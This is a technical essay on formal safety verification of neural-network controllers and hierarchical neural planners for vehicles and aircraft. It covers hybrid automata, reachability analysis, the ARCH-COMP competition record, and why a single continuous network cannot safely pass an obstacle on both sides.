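# Verifying hierarchical neural planners and other neural-network controlled systems that switch modes

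## Hybrid systems, neural planners and what a safety proof shows

Formal verification of a neural-network controller means trying to prove mathematically that a machine steered by the network cannot enter a dangerous state. The proof has to cover every situation within a stated range, whereas a road test or simulation covers only the situations that someone tried. Engineers want such proofs for cars, drones and aircraft because a learned controller usually has no specification beyond its training examples, and one that performs well on average can still fail disastrously in rare cases.

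The plant is the physical system that the network controls. The plant and the controller act on each other over time and together form the closed loop, and safety is a property of that loop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The car has not hit anything yet, but the mistake happened several steps earlier, so inspecting only the current command would not reveal it.

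In the simplest design, one network issues every command. In a hierarchical planner, one component picks a behaviour, such as stopping or proceeding, and a separate controller for each behaviour carries it out. The machine moves continuously through space but switches between behaviours in discrete jumps. Systems that combine continuous and discrete change are called hybrid systems, and computer scientists had a formal theory of them by the mid-1990s.

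### Modes, flows and guards

The standard notation for a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) illustrates it with a thermostat. The room temperature x is the continuous part of the state, and the heater setting, Off or On, is the discrete part, called the mode. Each mode has a flow, a differential equation that x obeys while the system is in that mode. The flow is ẋ = −0.1x in Off, where the room cools, and ẋ = 5 − 0.1x in On, where it warms.

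A guard is the condition under which a mode change may happen. The heater may go on once x < 19 and may go off once x > 21. An invariant condition limits how long a mode may last. Off requires x ≥ 18 and On requires x ≤ 22, so the heater must come on by the time the temperature falls to 18 degrees. (On its own, "invariant" usually has a stronger sense in verification. It means a set of states that the whole system never leaves once inside it, and such sets are used in proofs.) A reset gives the continuous variables their values just after a switch. The thermostat's reset leaves x unchanged because the temperature does not jump when the heater switches. In Henzinger's model of a train on a circular track, the variable is the distance to a gate. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, the reset changes this distance to some value between 1,900 and 4,900 metres, because the train is now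 approaching the same gate again.

Because the automaton may switch modes before it must, one starting temperature can lead to infinitely many trajectories, and a proof has to cover them all. Suppose the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The temperature reaches 19 after about 0.51 time units and 18 after about 1.05, and the automaton permits the switch at any moment in between.

A car about to turn left across oncoming traffic is another example. Its continuous state consists of its position p along the planned path, its speed v, the time t, and a predicted window of time during which an oncoming vehicle will occupy the place where the two paths cross. In its three modes, the car stops before the junction because the light will turn red, yields to the other vehicle, or proceeds ahead of it. The equations of motion are the same in all three, ṗ = v and v̇ = u, and the modes differ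 only in which controller supplies the acceleration u. The guards are conditions on position, speed and the predicted window. The reset leaves p and v unchanged, as with the thermostat, but here that is a real restriction because a car that switches from proceeding to yielding starts to yield at whatever speed it had built up for proceeding.

### The sampled closed loop

A digital controller runs once per control step of length δ. At time iδ it reads the state xᵢ, computes a control input uᵢ, and holds that input fixed until time (i+1)δ, while the plant follows ẋ = f(x, uᵢ). Engineers call this a zero-order hold. The network cannot respond to changes in the state between readings, so the plant runs on an input computed from a state that is up to δ old.

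Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use a slightly more realistic version, in which the controller needs time to compute, so its command takes effect one period late. Their test case is a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. The control step lasts one second, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and coming within 500 feet counts as a collision. Head-on, the aircraft close 1,300 feet in one step, more than the 1,000-foot width of the collision circle, so checking only the sampled instants could miss a collision. Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for examining only a discrete set of instants.

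Other work uses discrete time from the start. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the definition of a neural feedback system includes one network, a time step, a finite number of steps and a set of unsafe states for each step. This model is legitimate and easier to compute with, but a proof about it covers only the states at each step, not the motion between steps.

### The hierarchical planner

A hierarchical planner consists of a selector μ and N low-level planners κ₁ to κ_N. In the cases of most interest here all of them are neural networks. The selector's raw output is a vector of real numbers, and a fixed mapping m turns it into one of the N modes. A trigger is a moment at which the selector runs again and may change the mode. At control step i the planner does the following:

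- If step i is a trigger, the new mode is qᵢ = m(μ(xᵢ)). Otherwise the old mode stays, qᵢ = qᵢ₋₁.
- The low-level planner with number qᵢ reads xᵢ and computes uᵢ, which the controller holds until the next step.

The designer chooses the trigger rule. The selector might run every tenth control step, or whenever the state has changed markedly, for instance when the turning car revises its prediction about the oncoming vehicle. A proof has to cover this rule because changing it changes the closed loop, and the same networks may be safe under one rule and unsafe under another.

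The state of such a system includes the active mode. Suppose two cars have the same x, meaning the same position, speed, time and predicted window, but one is in the yield mode and the other in the proceed mode. Until the next trigger, the first brakes and the second accelerates. Predicting what happens next therefore requires the pair (q, x), where q is the mode, and also a clock if the trigger rule depends on elapsed time. States in Henzinger's automata have exactly this form, a mode paired with a point in continuous space. Clavière and colleagues similarly define the state of their closed loop as the state of the plant paired with the command now in force. If every control step is a trigger, however, the selector computes the mode afresh from x each time, so the planner does not need to store it.

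### Safety and the reachable set

A safety claim specifies a set I of possible initial states, a set S of unsafe states, and a time horizon T. The closed loop is safe up to T if no trajectory that starts in I enters S between time 0 and T. For the turning car, S contains every state in which the car is inside the crossing area during the oncoming vehicle's time window.

The reachable set R is the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from I, here within the horizon. Safety means that R and S have no state in common. Computing R exactly would settle whether the system is safe, but no program can do this for every hybrid system. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proves that reachability is undecidable even for timed automata, whose continuous variables are all clocks, if we add a single stopwatch, which is a clock that runs in some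 modes and stops in others. Undecidable means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can halt with the right answer for every automaton of this kind. The usual proof shows that a hybrid automaton can simulate a simple computer with two counters, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Henzinger shows that reachability is decidable for what he calls rectangular automata, in which each variable evolves independently of the others and its rate of change lies in a fixed range that is the same in every mode. If the range may differ between modes, reachability becomes undecidable, unless each switch that changes a variable's range also assigns that variable a new value. When a planner switches a car from proceeding to yielding, the car changes its acceleration but keeps its speed, so the exception does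 not apply.

Particular systems can still be proved safe, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every automaton and for trajectories of any length. Over a finite horizon, the usual obstacle is the amount of computation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes computing successive reachable sets exactly as generally intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear and the controller is a neural network.

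Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of R and may be larger. If this set does not intersect S, neither does R, and the system is safe.

### One interval through one neuron

A toy example shows how a set passes through a network and what can go wrong. The plant has one state x, which starts in [0, 1]. The controller is one neuron, u = ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. In one step the plant moves from x to x − u. States below −0.5 are unsafe.

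The crudest method pushes intervals through the calculation one operation at a time. Since x lies in [0, 1], 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1]. The ReLU cuts off the negative part, so u lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting [0, 1] from [0, 1] gives [−1, 1] for the next state. That set overlaps the unsafe region, so the verifier cannot certify the system.

Yet the system is safe, because the next state always lies in [0, 0.5]. For x up to 0.5, the neuron outputs zero and the state does not change. Above 0.5, the next state is 1 − x. The value −1 would require x = 0 and u = 1 together, but x = 0 gives u = 0. Interval arithmetic includes −1 because it does not track that both terms depend on the same x.

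As a remedy, Li and colleagues' tool, α,β-CROWN, carries linear bounds through the network instead of intervals. When a neuron's input y has the range [l, h], its output is 0 if h ≤ 0 and y if l ≥ 0. If the range straddles zero, the output lies between the lines αy and h(y − l)/(h − l), where α can be any value between 0 and 1. In the example, l = −1, h = 1 and y = 2x − 1, so the upper line is x and, with α = 0.5, the lower line is x − 0.5. Hence x − u lies between 0 and 0.5, which is enough to complete the proof.

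Another remedy is to split the initial set. On [0, 0.5], the neuron is off and the next state lies in [0, 0.5]. On [0.5, 1], plain intervals give [−0.5, 1] for the next state. Neither range contains a state below −0.5, so the crude interval method now succeeds too. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with repeated splitting and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

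At each control step, a verifier for a continuous-time plant first bounds the network's output over the current set of states, then follows the plant's differential equation through the whole control interval for every input within that bound, as in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). The next step starts from the resulting set. Any overestimation therefore carries forward, and over a long horizon it can grow until the computed set overlaps almost every region of the state space.

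### What the verdicts mean

Such a verifier returns "safe" or "uncertain". It is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system, and over-approximation guarantees this. "Uncertain" means only that the computed set intersects the unsafe set, or that the computation ran out of time or precision. The closed loop may be unsafe, or the intersection may contain only states that the loop can never reach, as with the interval [−1, 1] above. Kresse and colleagues likewise note in their definition of certified safety that failure to certify a controller does not imply that it is unsafe.

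Showing that a system is unsafe requires one actual trajectory that ends in the unsafe set. Many tools search for such a trajectory alongside the proof, which is why α,β-CROWN has three verdicts, "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". Better engineering can reduce the number of "unknown" verdicts but cannot eliminate them for hybrid systems in general. A sound method that always halted and certified every safe system would decide reachability, which the 1995 theorem proves is impossible.

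A "safe" result is also limited, because the proof concerns a model. In the ACAS Xu study by Clavière and colleagues, the two aircraft fly at the same altitude, the intruder holds its heading and speed and first appears 8,000 feet away, and the analysis covers 20 seconds. A proof under those assumptions would apply to every encounter that meets them, but not to one in which the intruder turns.

### Four places where a system can switch

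Many papers on neural-network control use the word "hybrid", but not always in the same sense. Even a single network under a zero-order hold makes a hybrid system in a weak sense, because the control input jumps at every control step. Those jumps come at known times and involve no choice between behaviours. Such choices can enter in four places, which put quite different demands on a verifier.

The plant itself may switch modes. A room with a thermostat has one flow when the heater is on and another when it is off, whoever operates the heater, and a machine that makes and breaks contact with the ground has different dynamics in each phase. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) allows for this by modelling the plant as a hybrid system with modes, guards and resets, controlled by a single network. *Case Study* (2019), on an autonomous racing car, extends the hybrid description to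 the car's observations. The guards in such models are explicit formulas, so the tools of classical hybrid-system verification apply to them directly.

The controller may instead be a bank of networks with a known rule for choosing among them. ACAS Xu is the standard example. Its designers replaced lookup tables of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that take up about three megabytes. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes the rule, which assigns one network to each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only five of the networks are used when the aircraft are at equal altitude. A verifier can apply the rule exactly, since it is a table. The choice of network still depends on earlier network output, though, because a network produced the previous advisory.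 If the computed set of states allows several advisories, the verifier has to follow each of them into a different network at the next step.

In some systems, including hierarchical neural planners, a learned network called the selector chooses the mode. Training, rather than a designer's table or formula, determines the guards, which are the boundaries between modes in the state space. To find which modes are possible from a set of states, the verifier has to bound the selector's output over that set and keep every mode it cannot exclude. Because the bounds are loose, it may keep modes that the selector would never choose from those states.

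Lastly, the switching may exist only in the verifier's description of a network. Verisig rewrites a network with L layers as a hybrid system with L + 1 modes so that existing hybrid-system tools can process it. These modes correspond to stages in evaluating the network, and the car or drone does not change its behaviour when the calculation moves from one to the next. A tool that handles these modes well may still be unable to handle a planner that chooses between yielding and proceeding.

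## Has verification work covered only single planners?

In January 2022 the designers of a hierarchical neural planner for cars wrote that earlier research on verifying neural-network controlled systems considers a single planner, whereas their own work addresses a hierarchical planner and thus a hybrid system. They cited five publications from 2019 and 2020, including those on the tools Verisig, ReachNN and NNV.

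According to this comparison, earlier verifiers dealt with single-network controllers and, by implication, not with hybrid systems. But a verifier for single-network controllers could also handle hybrid systems, because switching can occur in the plant as well as in the controller.

### Verisig and the switching plant

Verisig is such a verifier. Ivanov and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2018 and presented it at a conference in 2019. The plant can switch modes, like a car whose dynamics change when it drives from dry road onto ice, but the controller is a single network. The network reads measurements that an observation function computes from the plant's state.

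At the time, programs such as Flow* could compute reachable sets for hybrid systems, but they took differential equations as input, not networks. Other programs could bound a network's output but could not represent a plant with nonlinear dynamics. Ivanov and colleagues turned the network into differential equations so that programs like Flow* could handle it.

Their method applies to neurons that use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. For a fixed z, let s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−zt)). This function satisfies

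ds/dt = z · s · (1 − s),

and the right-hand side is quadratic in s. At t = 0, s is 0.5 whatever the value of z, and at t = 1 it equals σ(z). A hybrid-system tool can therefore evaluate the neuron by starting s at 0.5 and following the flow for one unit of artificial time. With z = 2, for example, s rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 at t = 0.5 and about 0.88 at t = 1, which is σ(2). If the tool knows only that z lies between 1 and 2, it follows all these flows together and ends with a set that contains the interval from 0.73 to 0.88.

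A network with N neurons per layer becomes a hybrid system with 2N continuous variables, a z and an s for each neuron. After one unit of artificial time, a guard ends the mode, and a reset computes the z values for the next layer and returns every s to 0.5. The plant's variables stay constant throughout, because in the model the network computes its output instantly. After the last layer, the plant resumes evolving under the new control input.

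Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to prove that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill in Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement-learning exercise, and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. In their speed comparison, a method based on integer programming was faster than Verisig on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. Verisig's conversion also works for the closely related tanh function but not for the ReLU, which many controllers use.

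They also proved that an algorithm can decide exactly which outputs a sigmoid network with one hidden layer can produce, under mild conditions on its weights and input range. For deeper networks, this holds if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. The result concerns a network on its own, so it does not conflict with the undecidability of reachability for hybrid systems.

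In principle, a user could apply the same conversion to a hierarchical planner by translating the selector and the low-level planners into hybrid systems, then joining them with guards that compare the selector's outputs. But Ivanov and colleagues pose and solve the problem for one network, so the 2022 comparison describes their controller correctly. Its only error is suggesting that their systems were not hybrid.

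### Several networks in one loop before 2022

Other researchers had already analysed systems with more than one network. Clavière and colleagues analysed the set of ACAS Xu networks in 2020. A related system, VerticalCAS, uses nine networks to advise pilots to climb or descend. Its equations come from a 2019 paper on reachability by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, where Verisig originated, verified a racing car's neural controllers and the learned selector that chose among them. The system was structured as a hierarchical planner, and the proof predates the January 2022 claim.

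The claim was therefore already false of verification research as a whole when it appeared, though it fairly described the controllers handled by the tools it cited. The 2022 method may still be new in a narrower sense, because it carries one reachable set through the decisions of a separately trained selector, whereas the racing-car proof treats each mode and each handover separately. The ACAS Xu analysis came close to the 2022 method, but it used a known rule instead of a learned selector.

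### The competition record from 2019 to 2026

A few research papers show what specialists could achieve on a system they chose. The yearly competition ARCH-COMP, where developers try their tools on shared benchmarks, is better evidence of what general-purpose tools could do. It is part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, and its category for neural-network controllers began in 2019.

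*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes that first edition, which had three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, one network issues a continuous command to one plant. In the fifth, a cart has to balance a pole. Its network has two outputs, and the cart receives a force of 10 if the first output is larger and −10 if the second is. Engineers call this bang-bang control. In a hierarchical planner's terms, the network selects between two trivial low-level planners, each of which issues one fixed command.

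NNV and Sherlock produced no result on the cart-pole. Verisig's developers retrained the network with tanh neurons, and Verisig then proved safety for half a second from only part of the initial set. The specification requires at least 12 seconds. The developers divided that part of the initial set into 100 pieces, which took an average of 947 seconds each, or about 26 hours in total if run one after another.

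The analysis was difficult because it had to branch whenever the computed set allowed either output to be the larger, with the tool following both forces. If this happens at every control step, there are 2^k paths after k steps, more than a million after 20. Some of these paths may exist only because the bounds are loose. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concluded that no feasible method yet existed for analysing hybrid systems with neural-network controllers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one benchmark, although the developers of all three tools signed it.

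The latest editions have more tools and more benchmarks but little more switching. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools and 12 benchmarks carried over from 2024. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four tools and the same 12 benchmarks. The bang-bang controller is gone, and although a cart-pole benchmark remains, the network's output now enters the equations of motion directly, so the network does not choose between two forces. Some benchmarks come with two or three networks, but these are alternative controllers, which the tools verify one at a time.

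Only VerticalCAS puts several networks into the same loop. Each of its nine networks corresponds to one possible previous advisory, such as "do not climb". Once a second, the active network takes as input the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. It then scores each of the nine advisories. The highest-scoring advisory goes to the pilot and determines which network runs next. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of ten steps.

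The counts in this table follow the benchmark descriptions for the three editions.

| Edition | Benchmarks | Plant with its own modes | Several networks in one loop | Separate learned selector | Results on the benchmark with discrete choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cart-pole: Verisig proved 0.5 seconds; NNV and Sherlock had no result |
| 2025 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | VerticalCAS: CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV settled all eight cases, JuliaReach four |
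| 2026 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | VerticalCAS: CORA and CROWN-Reach settled all eight cases, JuliaReach four |

The VerticalCAS entry is debatable because the pilot's acceleration depends on the advisory and on whether the aircraft already complies with it. If the pilot counts as part of the plant, then this plant arguably has modes too.

The eight cases combine four initial climb rates with two assumptions about how the pilot responds. Three are safe and five are unsafe. In 2026 CORA and CROWN-Reach needed less than 0.4 seconds for any one case, but these cases are much easier than the cart-pole because they hardly branch. Each starts from a single climb rate and a band of altitudes only four feet wide. Sasaki and colleagues explain that CROWN-Reach bounds the scores at every step and checks that only one advisory is possible. In the cases it proved safe, therefore, all the starting states apparently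 receive the same sequence of advisories, and the networks take over from one another in a fixed order. A verifier would have to follow at least two sequences for a car that should yield from some initial states and proceed from others.

The tools also used a simplified model of the pilot. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, and up to three choices at each of ten steps allow as many as 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. The organizers let tools assume instead that the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The "unsafe" results, which cover three of the four initial climb rates, still apply to the full specification because one unsafe sequence is enough to violate it. For the remaining rate, a descent at 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved safety under both assumptions but did not check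 the other sequences.

### Why research concentrated on one network

The sources give some reasons for this focus directly, and others are inferences from how the methods and the competition work.

Verifying even one network on its own is NP-complete, so every known exact algorithm can need exponential time in the worst case. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the methods available in 2018 for isolated networks did not extend to a closed loop with a nonlinear plant. In 2026 Sasaki and colleagues still call reasoning about networks inside control systems a key challenge. It would be natural to solve the problem for one network before adding a selector, but none of these authors gives that as the reason selectors were left out.

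The usual approximations also suit continuous controllers better than switching ones. Many tools replace the network, over the current set of states, with a polynomial plus an error interval. This works well when the network's output changes smoothly. In the 2019 competition, Sherlock approximated a cruise controller's network by a degree-one polynomial with an error of at most 0.12. For three other benchmarks, degree-two polynomials had errors between 0.03 and 0.09.

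When the cart-pole controller switches, its command jumps from −10 to 10 at the boundary where the two network outputs are equal. A polynomial p is continuous, so it has almost the same value c just before and just after the boundary. The errors on the two sides are then about |c + 10| and |c − 10|, and for any c at least one of them is 10 or more. This makes the error interval as wide as the full range of commands, so the approximation barely narrows down which force the cart receives. Raising the degree of p does not help, so the tool has to split the set at the boundary and follow each part separately, which brings back the branching that stopped Verisig.

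The 2019 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues confirms part of this account, since it attributes NNV's lack of a cart-pole result to the bang-bang controller. The argument about polynomials is an inference, but it applies to any method that encloses the command in a narrow band around a continuous function.

The benchmarks may have reinforced the focus on single networks. In both 2025 and 2026, the competition defined its subject as a plant ẋ = f(x, u) in which u is the output of a feedforward neural network. Developers who wanted to do well therefore had more reason to compute tighter bounds for this case than to support selectors. This too is an inference, and the effect may be modest because the organizers do not rank the tools. The organizers say they kept the same benchmarks in 2026 because several remain open. CROWN-Reach took about 58 minutes to prove that a single network brings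 a quadrotor to its target height, and no tool has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers in 2019, 2025 and 2026. For future editions, Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, richer plant dynamics and harder specifications. Richer dynamics could include plants that switch modes, but they do not mention learned selectors.

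### What the tools of 2026 accept as input

The competition's formats for sharing plants have become narrower. In 2019 the organizers supplied plants as Stateflow diagrams, SpaceEx models and MATLAB functions. Stateflow and SpaceEx can express modes and guards. By 2025 the organizers had found it more convenient to share plants in a plain form, such as a MATLAB function from which participants can read the differential equations. The networks come as separate files, mostly in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the specification is a text file.

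These files have no standard place for a rule that determines which network runs when. Sasaki and colleagues propose a unified file that would specify the feedback connection between controller and plant, the control period and the specification to verify. Such a format could help with hierarchical planners if it also described the modes and the trigger rule, but Sasaki and colleagues do not mention either.

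The verification tools are also limited. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach currently has native support for systems that combine several controllers with discrete time steps, so the developers of each tool wrote a custom algorithm for VerticalCAS. Both tools can analyse a bank of networks, but only after someone has programmed the switching for that particular system.

immrax, the fourth tool, has a different restriction. It treats the network as responding continuously to the plant, with no control step during which the command stays fixed. This changes the closed loop. On the single-pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when it holds each command for 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a violation under continuous feedback. A hierarchical planner also holds its mode from one trigger to the next, so a tool that cannot represent holding would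 be analysing a different planner.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a general overview of the field, has the same focus. It describes the subject as plants with neural-network feedback controllers and refers readers to the competition for recent techniques. The current challenges it lists for neural networks include scalability and the limited range of properties that tools can express, but not switching between controllers.

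If a tool accepts only one network, a user can sometimes pack the selector and all the low-level planners into a single file. CROWN-Reach, for example, builds on a library that accepts custom operations, so a custom operation could pick the active planner's command. Suppose the selector could choose either to yield, with an acceleration of −4 metres per second squared, or to proceed, with an acceleration of 2, from the current set of states. A tool that bounds only the final command obtains the whole interval from −4 to 2. This bound is sound, but it includes coasting at constant speed, which neither planner would command and which might take the car into the other vehicle's path. To exclude coasting, the tool has to keep a separate set of states for each mode.

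## Why one continuous network cannot pass an obstacle on both sides

If a single continuous network replaces the yield and proceed planners, coasting is no longer just a product of loose bounds. Suppose this network commands −4 metres per second squared from one state and 2 from another. Along any path between the two states, it must command every value between −4 and 2, including 0, which is coasting. Some of these intermediate commands may bring the car into the crossing area at the same time as the oncoming vehicle.

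*Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) states this point about intermediate commands as a proposition and uses it to justify a hierarchical design. The paper concludes that a single network that has to choose between several behaviours is either unsafe or extremely difficult to verify. The proposition holds once we add a missing premise, but it does not support a conclusion that broad.

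### The proposition, premise by premise

The first premise is that the plant follows ẋ = f(x, u), where f is Lipschitz continuous in x and continuous in u. A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant of g, such that ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all points x and x′. This constant limits how steep g can be.

The second premise is that the planner is one fully connected or convolutional network with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons, and that its output is the control input. Every such network is Lipschitz continuous, which means its steepness has a finite limit, though that limit can be very large. The limit exists because the network alternates weighted sums, whose steepness depends on the weights, with neurons whose slope never exceeds 1.

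Liu and colleagues say that trajectories branch if, during some control step, they all lie in a collection of separate sets and any two states in different sets are more than a fixed distance ε apart. For the turning car, these sets correspond to stopping, yielding and proceeding. According to the proposition, trajectories under a single network of the kind described never branch.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the trajectories first branch at step i. Then at the previous step there are two states, as close together as we like, whose successors lie in different sets more than ε apart. The plant must therefore have moved at clearly different rates from nearly identical states. Since f is continuous, the control inputs must also have differed clearly. This means the network's output jumped, which is impossible for a Lipschitz continuous function.

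This proof assumes that the trajectories do not start in separate groups, though Liu and colleagues never state this. The two nearly identical states exist only under that assumption. For example, if a car can start 100 metres or 20 metres from the junction but nowhere in between, a continuous network can proceed from one distance and yield from the other. The proof also treats a control step as a single, vanishingly short move, whereas the planner in their experiments holds each command for half a second.

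### A proof from connectedness

A cleaner proof avoids both problems. Let Φ(x) be the state at the end of a control step that begins in state x. The planner κ reads x and holds the input κ(x) constant during the step. The final state depends continuously on the initial state and the constant input, by a standard theorem on differential equations. Since κ is also continuous, Φ is continuous. Running several steps applies Φ repeatedly, so the state at any fixed time is a continuous function of the initial state.

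A set is connected if it is all in one piece, and a continuous map sends connected sets to connected sets. So if the initial set I is connected, the possible states at any later time also form one piece.

This argument yields a collision only under three conditions. The initial set must be connected. The planner must take at least one start to each side of the unsafe set. And at some moment the unsafe set must separate the two sides, so that any connected set reaching both sides touches it. The possible states at that moment then form a connected set with points on both sides, so at least one of them is unsafe. The proof uses only the planner's continuity, so it also applies to continuous controllers that are not neural networks.

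For the turning car, suppose the oncoming vehicle occupies the crossing area from t = 14 to t = 16 seconds, and the area extends from 4.5 to 14 metres along the car's path. At t = 15 seconds, the car is safe if its position is below 4.5 metres or above 14 metres. If the planner yields from some starts in a connected set and proceeds from others, then from at least one start the car must be between 4.5 and 14 metres at t = 15 seconds.

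Lamport (1984) used essentially the same argument in *Buridan's Principle* for a driver at an unguarded railway crossing. A driver who reaches the stop sign long before the train will cross, and one who reaches it after the train has arrived will wait. The car's position when the train arrives is a continuous function of the time the car reached the sign, so for some of these times the car is on the track. Because the track has width, those times form a range.

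### A two-second example

Consider a vehicle that drives forward at constant speed towards an obstacle two seconds away. Only its sideways position y matters. Initially y can be anywhere in [−1, 1], and the obstacle fills [−1, 1] at t = 2. The planner chooses a sideways speed u of at most 2 in either direction and holds it for one second, so it issues two commands before the vehicle reaches the obstacle. Even from y = −1, a vehicle that moves right at full speed ends at y = 3, well clear of the obstacle.

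Let the planner command u = ky and clip the result to [−2, 2]. The vehicle then moves away from the centre on whichever side it starts. This planner is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, since the formula

u = ReLU(ky + 2) − ReLU(ky − 2) − 2

gives exactly the clipped command. Its Lipschitz constant is k.

Near the centre the clipping has no effect, so one step takes y to y + ky = (1 + k)y, and two steps take it to (1 + k)²y. With or without clipping, the vehicle hits the obstacle exactly when its start satisfies |y| ≤ 1/(1 + k)². These colliding starts make up 1/121 of the initial set, or 0.83%, for k = 10 and about 0.01% for k = 100. Their share is never zero, because the command at y = 0 is 0 for every k.

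Without a larger Lipschitz constant, no continuous planner that uses both sides can send a smaller share of starts into the obstacle than u = ky does. If the constant is L, two starts a distance d apart are at most (1 + L)²d apart after two steps. A planner that uses both sides must spread some interval of starts across the whole obstacle, which is 2 wide. That interval must be at least 2/(1 + L)² long, or 1/(1 + L)² of the initial set. The planner u = ky reaches this minimum.

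The table shows how easily random testing can miss such a failure.

| k | Starts that collide | Stretch near zero over two steps | Chance that 100 random starts all miss | Chance that 10,000 all miss | Chance that 1,000,000 all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83% | 121 times | 44% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.0098% | 10,201 times | 99% | 38% | almost 0 |
| 999 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 times | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

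The share of colliding starts is the reciprocal of the stretch, so a designer can make collisions rarer only by making the closed loop more sensitive. This makes verification harder, because each step multiplies the width of a small set near zero by 1 + k. With k = 10, the interval from −0.001 to 0.001 grows to ±0.121 after two steps and stays well inside the obstacle. With k = 100, it grows to ±0.101 after one step and ±2.101 after two, so it covers the obstacle and both ways round it. The same factor magnifies any error in the bounds on the first command.

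This difficulty affects only a narrow band of starts. With k = 100, every start with |y| ≥ 0.02 receives the full command of 2 or −2, and a verifier can prove those 98% of starts safe in two pieces. The remaining band is easy to find and split into small pieces in a one-dimensional example. But a planner for the left turn has a five-dimensional state and many more control steps, and the location of the band is not known in advance.

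### The two single-planner experiments

Liu and colleagues trained a single network to make the left turn, using trajectories that followed human driving norms. The network has two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons each and a tanh output. The oncoming vehicle occupies the crossing area from t = 14 to t = 16. At t = 6 the car is between 60.4 and 60.3 metres before the zero point of its path and travels at 10.50 to 10.51 metres per second. Liu and colleagues chose this initial set, only ten centimetres wide, to include both starts from which the car should yield and starts from which it should proceed.

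To pass the obstacle on both sides, the network has to turn a difference of at most ten centimetres in starting position and 0.01 metres per second in starting speed into a gap of more than 9.5 metres eight seconds later. The computed reachable set was one connected region that overlapped the unsafe set, which on its own leaves the planner's safety uncertain. Liu and colleagues then simulated 100, 10,000 and one million starts from the same initial set. Collisions appeared only with the denser sampling, and those collisions prove that this planner is unsafe.

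The hundred collision-free starts were weak evidence of safety. If 1% of all starts led to a collision, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time.

In Liu and colleagues' highway-merging experiment, a car at 25 metres per second starts about 24 metres ahead of a truck travelling at a constant 24.5 to 25.5 metres per second. The car must join the highway before its side road ends at 150 metres, and only where its distance to the truck exceeds a threshold, here 19.75 metres. With the single network, the approximation error grew until the analysis stopped. The computed set ends where the truck reaches 40 metres, about two and a half seconds into the manoeuvre. At constant speed, the car would need 3.2 seconds to reach the stretch from 80 to 110 metres, where they look for a safe place to merge.

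They classify this system as unsafe too, and they attribute the breakdown to an extremely large Lipschitz constant. Neither conclusion is secure. An interrupted over-approximation supports only the verdict "uncertain", and unlike for the left turn, they describe no denser sampling here. They report no value for the Lipschitz constant. By their description, they analysed the single planner with ReachNN but used a newer tool, POLAR, for the hierarchical planner, which passed on both tasks. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the tools. The Lipschitz explanation is still plausible, because ReachNN relies on polynomial approximation, and a steep function needs a wide error interval.

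### What a single network can still do

From the left-turn result, Liu and colleagues infer that denser sampling will always reveal a counterexample for any other network of the same kind. This is too strong, because a planner that always yields is continuous, can be represented by a network, and never collides. Earlier in the same paper, they acknowledge that a planner that always brakes before the intersection may be safe, but they set it aside as inefficient. In the two-second example, a planner that always commands u = 2 passes on the right from every start.

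Even in the paper's own experiments, a constant command would have been enough to keep the car safe. In the left-turn test, a car that held its speed would be at least 23.6 metres along its path when the oncoming vehicle arrived, more than nine metres beyond the crossing area. In the merging test, a car that held its speed would stay more than 21 metres from the truck throughout the stretch from 80 to 110 metres. The single planner in the left-turn test failed because its training data paired neighbouring states with different behaviours, although one behaviour would have been safe from all of them.

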